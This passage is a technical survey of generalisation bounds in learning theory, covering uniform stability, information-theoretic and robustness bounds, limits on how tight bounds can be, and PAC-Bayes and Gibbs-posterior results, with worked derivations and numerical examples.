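With β = 1/√m the average gap is at most 0.02 for 10,000 examples, so the value of 4.9 must come from McDiarmid's inequality, which allows for the case where replacing one example shifts the losses on all the others in the same direction. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showed that such shifts mostly cancel. They proved that the mean square of the gap is of order γ² + 1/m, where γ is the largest change in loss when one example is replaced and is at most 2β.

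A short calculation shows why. Let gᵢ be the true risk minus the loss on zᵢ, both for a model trained with a fresh example in place of zᵢ, and average gᵢ over that fresh example. The average of all the gᵢ differs from the gap by at most 2γ. Each gᵢ has mean zero over zᵢ whatever the other examples are. Two of them, gᵢ and gⱼ, can therefore be correlated only through the effect of zⱼ on gᵢ and of zᵢ on gⱼ. Both effects have a standard deviation of at most γ, so the mean of gᵢgⱼ is at most γ², and the mean square of the average is at most γ² + 1/(4m). By Chebyshev's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

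R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) ≤ 2γ + √( (γ² + 1/(4m)) / δ ).

For β = 1/√m, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.13, so the guarantee is no longer vacuous. The bound is still loose for small δ because of the factor 1/√δ, which the later work aimed to replace with a logarithm of 1/δ.

Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 high-probability bound had such a logarithm but shrank slowly with m. In *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, Feldman and Vondrák (2019) came close to the best rate and obtained the first nearly optimal high-probability bounds for SGD with several passes over the data on convex problems. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) improved the dependence on δ in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* and asked whether the remaining factor ln m was necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) proved that it is not in *Logarithmic-Free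 Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.

Each of these bounds is the sum of a sampling term of order √(ln(1/δ)/m) and a stability term:

| Bound | Order of the stability term | With γ = 1/√m and δ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ · √(m ln(1/δ)) | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(γ ln(1/δ)) | m^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ · ln m · ln(m/δ) | (ln m)²/√m |
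| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ · ln m · ln(1/δ) | ln m/√m |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ · ln(1/δ) | 1/√m |

These are rates, and at ordinary sample sizes the constants can matter more. Using the constants in the last of these papers, with β = 1/√m and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 5.4 at m = 10,000, slightly worse than the 2002 bound, and falls below 1 only beyond about 300,000 examples.

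The rate cannot improve further. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed stable learners with a gap of order γ + 1/√m. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, built one for which the term γ ln(1/δ) is also necessary, at every δ down to about e^(−cm) for a constant c. This learner is artificial, and its number of features is typically exponential in m. A particular optimiser may well do better, but proving this requires facts about it beyond its stability parameter, such as the curvature of its loss.

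### Information about the sample

A learner can also generalise because its output reveals little about the sample. The mutual information I(S; A(S)) measures how much it reveals. For each sample, take the KL divergence from the distribution of the output given that sample to the distribution of the output over all samples, then average over samples. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved in 2017 that for losses between 0 and 1

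| expected gap | ≤ √( I(S; A(S)) / 2m ).

A learner that ignores the data has zero mutual information, and its expected gap is also zero. For the learner that outputs the best of the 1,000 coin-flippers, each classifier is equally likely to be chosen, so the mutual information is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. With 100 points, the bound is 0.186, not far above the actual expected gap of 0.16.

The proof compares the real pair, a sample with the hypothesis learned from it, to a decoupled pair, in which the hypothesis comes from a different, independent sample. In the decoupled pair the hypothesis is fixed relative to S, so the argument behind Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the mean of exp(t · gap) is at most exp(t²/8m). The Donsker–Varadhan inequality transfers this to the real pair at the price of the KL divergence between the two, which is the mutual information:

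t · (expected gap) ≤ I(S; A(S)) + t²/8m.

Choosing t = √(8m · I(S; A(S))) gives the bound, and applying the argument to the negative of the gap gives the absolute value.

Both sides are averages over samples, so the theorem gives no guarantee for most individual samples. For example, a learner that ignores the data on 99% of samples and memorises it on the remaining 1%, with a gap near 1 there, has an expected gap of about 0.01, and the rare samples add little to the mutual information. Large positive and negative gaps can also cancel in the average. PAC-Bayes bounds usually hold with high probability. They also replace the distribution of the output over all samples, which depends on the unknown D, with a prior that the user chooses.

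For a deterministic learner with continuous weights, the mutual information is often infinite because the exact weights can identify the sample. Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026) state in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* that even for noisy learners it grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which makes the bound vacuous for deep networks. In 2020, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed using conditional mutual information instead. They imagine m pairs of examples, with a coin toss deciding which member of each pair goes into the training set, and measure how much the output reveals about the tosses once the pairs are known. This quantity is at most m ln 2, however many weights the model has.

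The original version has a deeper problem in stochastic convex optimisation. Livni's *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* proves that any algorithm that minimises the true risk in this setting must have mutual information that depends on the dimension. Yet stability guarantees a dimension-free rate for the regularised learner on the same problems, so a learner can memorise a lot about the sample and still generalise well.

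### Algorithmic robustness

Stability compares two models at one test point. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor (2012) instead compared one model at two nearby points. Divide the space of examples into K cells in advance. An algorithm is robust with error ε(S) if, whenever a training example and another possible example lie in the same cell, the losses of A(S) on them differ by at most ε(S). With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute gap is then at most

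ε(S) + √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / m ).

With 10,000 examples, the square root is 0.12 for 100 cells and passes 1 at about 7,200 cells, which is very few for high-dimensional inputs. Classifying each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image as dark or light already gives 2^784 cells.

Despite its name, this bound is uniform. Its proof uses only the fact that the share of training examples in each cell is close to the cell's probability, which does not depend on the learner. The same inequality therefore holds for all hypotheses at once, each with its own ε(h, S).

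### What one has to know about the algorithm

The best possible algorithm-dependent bound is at least as good as the best one-sided uniform bound, but one that we can prove can be much worse. For the learner that picks the best coin-flipper, the union bound gives 0.22, and the only fact it uses about the learner is that it chooses among 1,000 classifiers. Uniform stability gives a vacuous bound, because replacing one of the 100 training points can change which classifier the learner picks, and any two different classifiers give opposite predictions on some input. The union bound also holds however the learner chooses among the classifiers, while a stability bound has to be proved again whenever the training procedure changes.

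When a deterministic classifier's prediction changes, its 0–1 loss changes by 1 at some labelled point. So if γ is below 1, replacing a training example never changes any prediction, which means that the learner's predictions don't depend on its data. Stability analyses of classifiers therefore use a continuous loss or a randomised output. Older results on the nearest-neighbour rule used a weaker condition that averages over samples.

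Even with a continuous loss, uniform stability gives no useful bound for networks that fit any labels, as those in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues very nearly did. If a sample contains an input x labelled +1 and we change that label to −1, the network fits the new label, so its loss at (x, +1) rises from near zero to near the maximum. β must bound this change for every sample, including those with random labels, so it is large however well the network behaves on real data. Fitting random labels makes Rademacher complexity bounds uninformative in the same way.

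Useful stability results for deep learning need further assumptions. *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (2020) introduces a weaker condition that depends on the data distribution and still gives bounds that depend logarithmically on 1/δ. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) covers networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights, which ordinary training may not find. Information-theoretic bounds have similar problems. According to *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (2022), they are often vacuous in realistic settings, require a modified training algorithm, or are hard to compute and to relate to properties of the network.

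### Bounds that cannot be tight everywhere

A bound can be valid and still far above the true risk. In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than a dozen proposed bounds on neural networks, and none was reliably close. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether better proofs could fix this. They call a bound uniformly tight if, with high probability, it is close to the true risk for every combination of algorithm and distribution. They considered realisable distributions, those for which some hypothesis in H has zero true risk, since an impossibility result for this easier case also holds in general.

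One of their theorems concerns bounds computed for a known class H from only the sample and the learned hypothesis. Suppose H has a large VC dimension d and the sample size m is at most d/2. Then for every function of the hypothesis and the sample, there are an algorithm and a realisable distribution for which the probability that the function comes within 1/8 of the true risk, up to a term that vanishes as d grows, is not noticeably above 1/2.

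The proof reuses the construction that showed why a finite VC dimension is necessary, where D is uniform over d shattered points and the labels are random. We consider two learners.

- A learner biased towards the correct labelling outputs it every time, and has a true risk of 0.
- A learner that outputs a random labelling consistent with the sample only guesses the unseen labels, so its true risk is again about 1/4 or more.

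In both cases, the output is a uniformly random labelling and the sample agrees with it. Someone given only the output and the sample cannot tell which learner produced them, so any estimate is wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of the cases.

Gastpar and colleagues believe that the theorem covers VC, Rademacher, norm-based and margin bounds, as well as PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, but they acknowledge that others may disagree. The theorem counts all 2^d labellings equally, and most of them look like random noise, which nobody expects to learn. It therefore does not imply that any of these bounds is loose for a particular network on a particular task. Gastpar and colleagues reply that many bounds are published without an assumption that would exclude such labellings. This is a fair criticism of the claim that a bound explains generalisation, but a bound could still be tight on real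 images.

Knowing the algorithm removes the ambiguity between the two learners, but the learner's error can still be ambiguous. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with parity functions, which label a string of d bits by whether the number of 1s in some fixed set of positions is odd. Any two parities disagree on half of all strings. Suppose a learner sees m < d random strings and outputs a member of a particular family of 2^m parities (a linear subspace) whenever one fits the sample. If the true parity belongs to the family, the learner often finds it and has zero error. If not, a member of the family may still fit the sample, and the learner then outputs it and has an error of 1/2. Even with the sample and a full description of the algorithm, we cannot always tell which has happened.

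They proved that, for any such learner, every estimate based on the algorithm and the sample has a probability below 0.86 of coming within 0.25 of the true error on at least one parity. In a version with 11 labels, the error is either 0 or 10/11, and every estimate has a probability of at most 0.6 of coming within 0.45 of it on at least one task, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss between the two values.

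The general theorem assumes a finite collection of realisable distributions, divided into two groups. It also assumes that no algorithm can reliably reach an error below some level α on a distribution drawn at random from the whole collection. Samples from the two groups must be hard to tell apart, so the total variation distance between their distributions (the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event) must be sufficiently below 1. If an algorithm then reliably reaches error ε on the first group, no estimate of its error is reliably accurate to within (α − ε)/2 across the collection, and this margin grows as the algorithm's error on the first group falls.

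This failure is stronger than the one in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. There the gap is tiny and only uniform convergence fails to show this, so a different proof could succeed. In the parity example, the sample itself lacks the necessary information. But the result requires a bound to work for all the distributions in the collection. Gastpar and colleagues stress that bounds for a specific algorithm and distribution can be tight, and recommend that authors state which distributions or algorithms their bounds are meant for.

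### Which algorithms have tight bounds

The same team, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, took up this question in a follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025). They fix a collection of distributions, draw one at random, and ask whether some function of the sample, chosen with full knowledge of the algorithm, is close to the algorithm's true risk. Their negative results concern algorithms that favour a set F of hypotheses, meaning they output a member of F that fits the sample whenever one exists.

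If the VC dimension d is large enough and m is at most √d/10, there are a set F and a collection of distributions for which, with every such algorithm, any estimate is wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. A second theorem gives nearly the same result for any set F of about 2^m almost uncorrelated hypotheses. The first theorem's condition on m is demanding, since 50,000 training examples would require d to be at least 2.5 × 10¹¹. The researchers leave open what happens when m is well above √d but well below d.

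A tight bound exists if removing several examples from the sample has little effect on the algorithm's loss. This stability makes it possible to estimate the loss by training on part of the sample and testing on the rest. A tight bound can therefore exist without explaining why the algorithm generalises.

Gastpar and colleagues also relate tightness to the variance of the algorithm's true risk given the sample. Several distributions in the collection could produce the same sample, and the true risk of the learned hypothesis may differ between them. If it varies little, its average is a good estimate, but if it varies a lot, no estimate can be good. This nearly restates what a tight bound requires, but it attributes the difficulty to what the sample leaves undetermined.

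Later work has not settled how much this matters for practical networks. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite meaningful negative results and some positive indications, and consider the question unclear. They go further than asking authors to state their assumptions and propose a specific one, a preference for short programs given all the information already available. Among all the functions that agree with a training set, every possible label at an unseen input is equally common, so a learner that beats chance must start with a preference that does not come from the data. Past tasks cannot justify that preference either, because the same counting applies to predicting the next task. No computer can carry out the resulting method exactly, so it provides an ideal for comparison but no bound that one could calculate for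 a trained network.

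## PAC-Bayes bounds: a cost for moving away from a prior

The union bound usually gives every hypothesis an equal share of the failure probability δ, but the shares can differ. If each h gets the share δ·π(h), where π is a distribution fixed before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives for all h at once

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

This is a version of the Occam's razor bound, and it is tighter for the hypotheses that π favours. It is useless for a continuous π, which gives each h probability zero. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by bounding the average risk of hypotheses drawn from a distribution ρ, with KL(ρ‖π) in place of ln(1/π(h)). Alquier describes them as a generalisation of the union bound that allows hypothesis sets of any size but requires the learner to output a distribution instead of a single hypothesis. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson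 published a forerunner in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999.

### Deriving the bound

Let gap(h) = R(h) − R_S(h), and let E_ρ be the average over hypotheses drawn from ρ. We must fix the prior π and a number λ > 0 before drawing the sample. The derivation follows Alquier and has three steps.

**Change of measure.** The Donsker–Varadhan inequality relates an average under ρ to an average under π. For any bounded function f of the hypothesis and any ρ,

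E_ρ[f] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(f)].

To prove it, let π_f be the distribution whose density is proportional to π(h)·exp(f(h)). Writing out the definitions gives KL(ρ‖π_f) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[f] + ln E_π[exp(f)]. The left-hand side cannot be negative, which is the inequality, and it is zero when ρ = π_f. With f = λ·gap, and with W as a name for E_π[exp(λ·gap(h))], this becomes

λ · E_ρ[gap] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln W.

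W depends on the sample but not on ρ. Because W is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, W is at most 1/δ times its mean over samples.

By Hoeffding's lemma, for a fixed h, the mean of exp(λ·gap(h)) over samples is at most exp(λ²/(8m)). Because the prior does not depend on the sample, we can average over samples before averaging over hypotheses, so the mean of W is also at most exp(λ²/(8m)).

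Putting the steps together and dividing by λ gives the PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over S, every posterior ρ satisfies

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R_S] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λ/(8m).

Because ρ does not appear in W, the same set of bad samples covers all posteriors. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, point out that the usual assumptions (a prior chosen without the data, a bounded loss and independent examples) are needed only to bound the mean of W. The prior can therefore depend on the sample in principle, but then the two averages cannot be swapped, and bounding the mean of W requires a new argument.

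### A class of a million hypotheses

For a given KL divergence, the sum of the added terms is smallest at λ = √(8m(KL + ln(1/δ))), where it equals √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2m)). Suppose there are 2²⁰ hypotheses (about a million) with a uniform prior, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If the posterior spreads its probability evenly over K hypotheses, the KL divergence is ln(2²⁰/K).

| Hypotheses sharing the posterior | KL | Best λ | Added terms |
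|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | 1,161 | 0.029 |
| 1,024 | 6.9 | 891 | 0.022 |
| about 142,000 | 2 | 632 | 0.016 |
| all 1,048,576 | 0 | 490 | 0.012 |

The complexity term for a single hypothesis is 0.029, exactly as in the union bound. With all the hypotheses it is 0.012, the same as in Hoeffding's bound for one hypothesis fixed in advance, because this posterior ignores the data. Between these extremes, the term shrinks gradually as the posterior spreads over more hypotheses, and the guarantee covers their average error. The average training error usually rises as the posterior spreads. If the best hypothesis errs on 8% of the sample and the best 142,000 err on 9% on average, the bounds are 10.9% and 10.6%, so the spread-out posterior has a slightly better bound here.

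The values in the table assume that λ suits the KL divergence, which the learner finds out only after training. If someone sets λ = 632 expecting a KL of 2 and the learner then picks a single hypothesis, the added terms are 0.035 instead of 0.029. One remedy is to apply the union bound over several values of λ, so that the user can take whichever gives the smallest bound. With the ten powers of e between 1 and 10,000, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(10/δ).

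McAllester's 1999 bound has no λ. In Alquier's statement, the added term is

√( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln m + 8) / (2m − 1) ).

Matthias Seeger proved a bound in terms of the binary kl, and Andreas Maurer improved it in 2004. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once,

kl( E_ρ[R_S] ‖ E_ρ[R] ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

The inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)² turns this into a square-root bound. These are the added terms for the same class and sample size:

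| Form of the bound | KL = 13.9 | KL = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ set in advance for this KL | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| Best of ten values of λ | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Seeger–Maurer, as a square root | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| McAllester, 1999 | 0.049 | 0.042 |

When training errors are rare, the Seeger–Maurer bound is much tighter than its square-root version. If the posterior makes no training errors, the complexity term shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m, and the bound on the average risk is 0.0022 for a KL of 13.9 and 0.0010 for a KL of 2.

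### A prior over continuous weights

Let the hypothesis be a vector of d weights. The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ for each weight, and the posterior is a Gaussian centred at a learned vector w with standard deviation s. The KL divergence is then

‖w‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) · [ s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ].

If s = σ, the second part vanishes and the number of weights does not appear. But the posterior then adds noise as large as the prior's spread to each weight, which may ruin the predictions. With s = σ/10, each weight adds 1.8 to the KL divergence. For a network with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 examples, this alone brings the square-root term to about 5.5, so the bound is vacuous. As s goes to zero, the KL divergence grows without limit.

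The bound is therefore useful only if the network stays accurate under fairly large changes to its weights. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for neural networks by searching for the posterior that minimises a PAC-Bayes bound. Their bounds apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from that posterior.

### All posteriors at once, or one rule and one draw

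The bound derived above holds for all posteriors ρ simultaneously. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, stresses that his version of the proof takes the supremum over ρ inside the average over samples. A learner may therefore choose ρ in any way after seeing the data. In this respect the classical bound is a uniform-convergence bound over distributions instead of hypotheses, with a complexity term that depends on the distribution.

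A standard PAC-Bayes bound limits only the average risk over the posterior. A posterior with an average risk of 0.05 could give probability 0.05 to hypotheses that are always wrong and the rest to perfect ones. This is acceptable if the user draws a new hypothesis for every prediction, but most people train once and keep the result. A disintegrated PAC-Bayes bound covers a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior.

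**Theorem.** Fix a prior π, a number λ > 0 and a rule that assigns a posterior ρ_S to every sample S. Draw S, and then draw one hypothesis h from ρ_S. With probability at least 1 − δ over both draws,

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ( ln(ρ_S(h)/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λ/(8m).

Catoni gave early results of this type. Rivasplata and colleagues prove a general version in which any function f(h, S) can replace λ·gap(h):

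f(h, S) ≤ ln(ρ_S(h)/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) + ln E_S E_π[exp(f(h, S))],

where E_S is the average over samples. The proof does not need the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Average exp(f(h, S))·π(h)/ρ_S(h) over h drawn from ρ_S. The density ρ_S(h) cancels, and what remains is at most the average of exp(f(h, S)) under the prior. Markov's inequality, applied to the random pair of S and h, then gives the result, and Hoeffding's lemma limits the last term when f = λ·gap.

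The average of ln(ρ_S(h)/π(h)) over the posterior is the KL divergence, so the two versions have similar complexity terms, but the term for a single draw can be above or below the average. In the Gaussian example with s = σ and ‖w‖ = 10σ, the KL divergence is 50, and the term for a single draw has a standard deviation of 10. For a posterior spread evenly over 142,000 of the million hypotheses, every draw gives the same value, about 2, so the drawn hypothesis has the same guarantee as the average, 0.016.

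Blanchard and Fleuret (2007), in *Occam's hammer*, reach a similar bound by counting failures, and their argument shows why a spread-out posterior helps. Suppose a learner always chooses a set of hypotheses with total prior probability a, then draws one of them in proportion to the prior. Let the bound for each hypothesis fail on at most a fraction δa of samples, rather than δ. On average over samples, the hypotheses whose bounds fail have total prior probability at most δa. Even if they all lie in the chosen set, they make up at most a fraction δ of it on average, so the bound for the drawn hypothesis fails with probability at most δ. Using δa in place of δ in Hoeffding's bound adds ln(1/a) to ln(1/δ). For a = 0.135 the added term is 2, and the result is again 0.016. Sets of varying size need a second prior, over the size. The method works with any bound for a single hypothesis, including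 the exact binomial calculation.

The rule in the theorem has to be the one that produced h. Otherwise someone could look at h and then name a different posterior that gives it a low density. For example, naming the prior would make the complexity term zero, however h was chosen. This restriction is mild because the rule can be as elaborate as we like. Rivasplata and colleagues note that a single rule can describe a whole family, such as all Gaussians with parameters fitted to the data.

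The disintegrated bound is thus an algorithm-dependent bound for a randomised learner. For a deterministic learner, it does not improve on the union bound in the finite example, because ρ_S(h)/π(h) is 2²⁰ and the added terms are again 0.029. With a continuous prior, the ratio is infinite for such a learner. The theorem covers a network drawn at random near the trained one, so Nagarajan and Kolter's suspicion that no PAC-Bayes argument can give a good bound for a single trained network is still open.

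### From the average gap to the largest gap

All of these proofs rest on W, and λ determines which hypotheses matter in it. Define

C(λ) = (1/λ) ln E_π[ exp(λ·gap(h)) ].

By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, C(λ) is the largest value of E_ρ[gap] − KL(ρ‖π)/λ over all ρ, so each unit of KL divergence carries a penalty of 1/λ. C(λ) never decreases as λ grows. As λ goes to zero, the penalty becomes too large to justify any move away from the prior, and C(λ) approaches the prior's average gap. As λ grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, and C(λ) approaches the largest gap on the prior's support (ignoring sets of probability zero if the prior is continuous).

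Suppose that on some sample one hypothesis in a million has a gap of 0.5 and the rest have a gap of zero. The average gap is 0.0000005, and C(1) is close to it. C(30) is 0.05, C(100) is 0.36 and C(1,000) is 0.49. The change happens around λ = ln(1,000,000)/0.5 ≈ 28, where the exponential begins to outweigh the rarity of the bad hypothesis.

At one end of this scale is the gap of a distribution chosen without the data, and at the other is the quantity that uniform convergence limits. But C(λ) depends on the unknown true risks, so a guarantee has to go through the limit from Markov and Hoeffding:

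C(λ) ≤ ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/(8m).

The term λ/(8m) reaches 1 at λ = 8m, which makes the bound vacuous. For a finite class of M hypotheses with a uniform prior, λ can stay well below that, because the largest gap is at most C(λ) + ln(M)/λ. For a million hypotheses, a λ of about 1,200 is enough. In an infinite class, the worst hypotheses can have a tiny prior probability. If a bad network requires each of 1.65 million weights to fall in an interval of prior probability 1/10, the negative natural logarithm of its prior probability is 3.8 million. For a gap of 0.5, C(λ) reflects such networks only when λ is above about 7.6 million, where λ/(8m) is about 95 with 10,000 examples.

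A sharper inequality than Hoeffding's would not help. Consider a hypothesis that guesses at random between two equally common labels. On a fraction 2^(−m) of samples, it makes no training errors and its gap is 0.5. These samples alone make the mean of exp(λ·gap) at least exp(λ/2 − m ln 2), so the bound on C(λ) cannot be below 0.5 − (m ln 2)/λ. At λ = 10m this is 0.43, even if the class contains no other hypothesis. For large λ, samples that are almost never drawn dominate the mean in Markov's inequality.

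So C(λ) moves from the average gap to the largest one, but the guarantee for it fails before it reaches the largest gap. Counting labellings gives a good uniform bound for classes with finite VC dimension. The PAC-Bayes argument with the KL divergence does not recover that bound, and for simple threshold rules it cannot do so with any choice of prior.

### Gibbs posteriors and temperature

For a fixed λ, the Donsker–Varadhan formula also identifies the posterior with the smallest bound. Minimising E_ρ[R_S] + KL(ρ‖π)/λ over all ρ gives the Gibbs posterior with β = λ, where

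ρ_β(h) = π(h) · exp(−β R_S(h)) / Z, with Z = E_π[exp(−β R_S)].

The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability of each state of a system from its energy. Here the training error has the role of energy and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the posterior is the prior. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training error. A hypothesis with a training error one percentage point lower than another has 2.7 times the density relative to the prior at β = 100, and 22,000 times at β = 1,000. (Multiples of the training error are only one possible choice for the exponent.)

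Alquier warns that a bad choice of λ does more harm with a Gibbs learner than with empirical risk minimisation. It loosens the guarantee in both cases, but it also makes the Gibbs learner's predictions worse, because λ sets that learner's temperature. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the same hypothesis whatever the value of λ.

Gibbs posteriors matter beyond PAC-Bayes because stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a version of SGD with added random noise, approaches one after enough steps under fairly general conditions. At high temperatures, meaning small β, such a learner generalises whatever the data. Maurer, in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, proved in 2024 that with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and one draw from ρ_β,

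R(h) − R_S(h) ≤ β/m + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

The proof is a stability argument. Replacing one training example changes β·R_S(h) by at most β/m for every h, so the posterior changes little. For m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 100, the bound is 0.022, while the earlier bound by Rivasplata and colleagues, as Maurer states it, is about 0.10. The newer bound rises to 0.11 at β = 1,000 and is vacuous when β ≥ m.

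No bound of this type can be much tighter at low temperatures, because its value is the same for real and random labels, and a cold Gibbs learner over a rich enough class fits both. The bound must therefore be large enough to cover the generalisation gap on random labels. Yet in experiments by Dziugaite and Roy in 2018, Gibbs learners trained on real labels still generalised when β was larger than m.

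### The volume of good hypotheses

Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, replaces β with a quantity that depends on the data. Let V(t) be the prior probability of all hypotheses with training error at most t. Maurer starts from the disintegrated bound, where the complexity term for a Gibbs posterior is −β R_S(h) − ln Z. Counting only the hypotheses with training error at most R_S(h) + r in the average that defines Z gives

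Z ≥ V(R_S(h) + r) · exp( −β (R_S(h) + r) ).

The complexity term is therefore at most βr + ln(1/V(R_S(h) + r)) for every r. Call the smallest of these values Λ. For losses between 0 and 1 and m of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

kl( R_S(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ( Λ + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

At r = 1, every hypothesis counts towards V, so V = 1 and Λ is at most β, which recovers a high-temperature bound. A smaller r gives a better bound if many hypotheses have a training error close to that of h. The guarantee for the hypothesis drawn then improves with the prior volume of hypotheses that fit the data about as well or better, wherever they are in the class.

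The bound can remain finite even in the limit of zero temperature. If the hypotheses with the lowest training error have total prior probability p > 0, then Λ is at most ln(1/p) for every β. In a finite class of M hypotheses with a uniform prior, the learner in this limit picks at random among the K hypotheses tied for the lowest error, and Λ is at most ln(M/K). A single minimiser gives the usual ln M. In the class of 2²⁰ hypotheses, having 1,024 minimisers would reduce the maximum Λ from 13.9 to 6.9. Maurer also shows that for classifiers with continuous weights and a bias term, p is positive if some hypothesis classifies all training examples with a positive margin and the prior has positive density everywhere.

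Random labels test the bound as they tested uniform convergence. If coin tosses assign one of two labels to each input, each hypothesis fits the whole sample with probability 2^(−m), so the prior volume p of hypotheses with no training errors is 2^(−m) on average. With high probability, ln(1/p) is therefore not much below m ln 2, even if the class is rich enough to fit the labels. At zero temperature, the bound on the true risk is then about 0.5 or more, which is correct. With the same class, prior and inputs, real labels can give a much larger p and so a much smaller bound.

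As a rough illustration, Maurer considers 10,000 MNIST training examples, a test error of about 0.01 and β = 100,000. The bound can explain such an error if hypotheses with training error below 0.001 have a prior probability of about e^(−100), or 4 × 10^(−44). This is a modest requirement for a large network, but nobody can check it by drawing networks from the prior and counting. Maurer concedes that the bound seems impossible to compute, and it also assumes an exact Gibbs posterior, which practical algorithms only approximate.

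The result supports the old idea that networks in wide, flat regions of low training error generalise well. A known objection is that rescaling a network's weights can make a wide region narrow without changing the function the network computes. Maurer replies that the change of coordinates must also be applied to the prior, which leaves the region's prior volume unchanged. This seems right, but it means that a region is "wide" only relative to a chosen prior.

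### How cold a learner should be when labels are noisy

A valid bound at low temperature does not imply that low temperature is a good choice. In March 2026 Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, worked out how the temperature affects the error when no hypothesis is perfect. Their learner picks the posterior that minimises

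m · H(E_ρ[R_S]) + c · KL(ρ‖π),

where H(q) is the entropy in bits of a coin with heads probability q, the KL divergence is also in bits, and the posterior's average training error may not exceed 1/2. The number c, which they call λ, multiplies the KL divergence, so a large c keeps the posterior near the prior. The λ in the derivation above has the opposite effect. The solution is again a Gibbs posterior, with β = (m/c)·ln((1 − L)/L), where L is its own average training error. Setting c = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian prediction with a noise level estimated from the data.

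That choice overfits. Suppose some posterior with a KL divergence of at most 10 from the prior has true error L*. For c = 1 and the worst combination of prior and data distribution, the learner's error approaches 1 − 2^(−H(L*)) as m grows. For L* = 0.1 this limit is 0.28, nearly three times the achievable error. The worst-case error stays above L* for any constant c. It converges to L* if c grows with m, but more slowly than m/ln m. If c grows faster than m, the learner hardly moves from the prior and underfits.

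The best c is of order √m, up to logarithms, and brings the error to within about 1/√m of L*. The inverse temperature β is then also of order √m. The bound derived from Hoeffding's lemma gives the same order, since its best λ is √(8m(KL + ln(1/δ))). With c = 1, β is instead of order m, and is about 2.2m when the average training error is 0.1.

The bad case again comes from choosing the luckiest of many hypotheses. Each hypothesis reads one bit of the input. One has error 0.1 and prior probability 1/10. Infinitely many others have error 0.27, with prior probabilities that fall slightly faster than 1/i for the i-th. Each of these fits the whole sample with probability 0.73^m, so the first to do so appears at around i = 0.73^(−m). With c = 1, a posterior on this hypothesis has a KL divergence of about 0.454m bits and no training errors. A posterior on the good hypothesis has a KL divergence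 of only 3.3 bits, but its errors add m·H(0.1), or 0.469m. For large m, the learner therefore chooses the bad hypothesis. With c = √m, the total is far higher for the bad hypothesis than for the good one.

Zhu and colleagues prove that full Bayesian prediction can fail in the same way if its prior on the noise level does not change with m. They leave open whether it also succeeds when c grows at the right rate.

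Maurer's bound remains valid in this example. At zero temperature, the hypotheses that fit the whole sample have a total prior probability of roughly 0.73^m, so the bound limits the true error to about 0.27. The actual error is also about 0.27, so the bound is nearly tight even though the gap between training and true error is large.

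## Letting the user choose the complexity function

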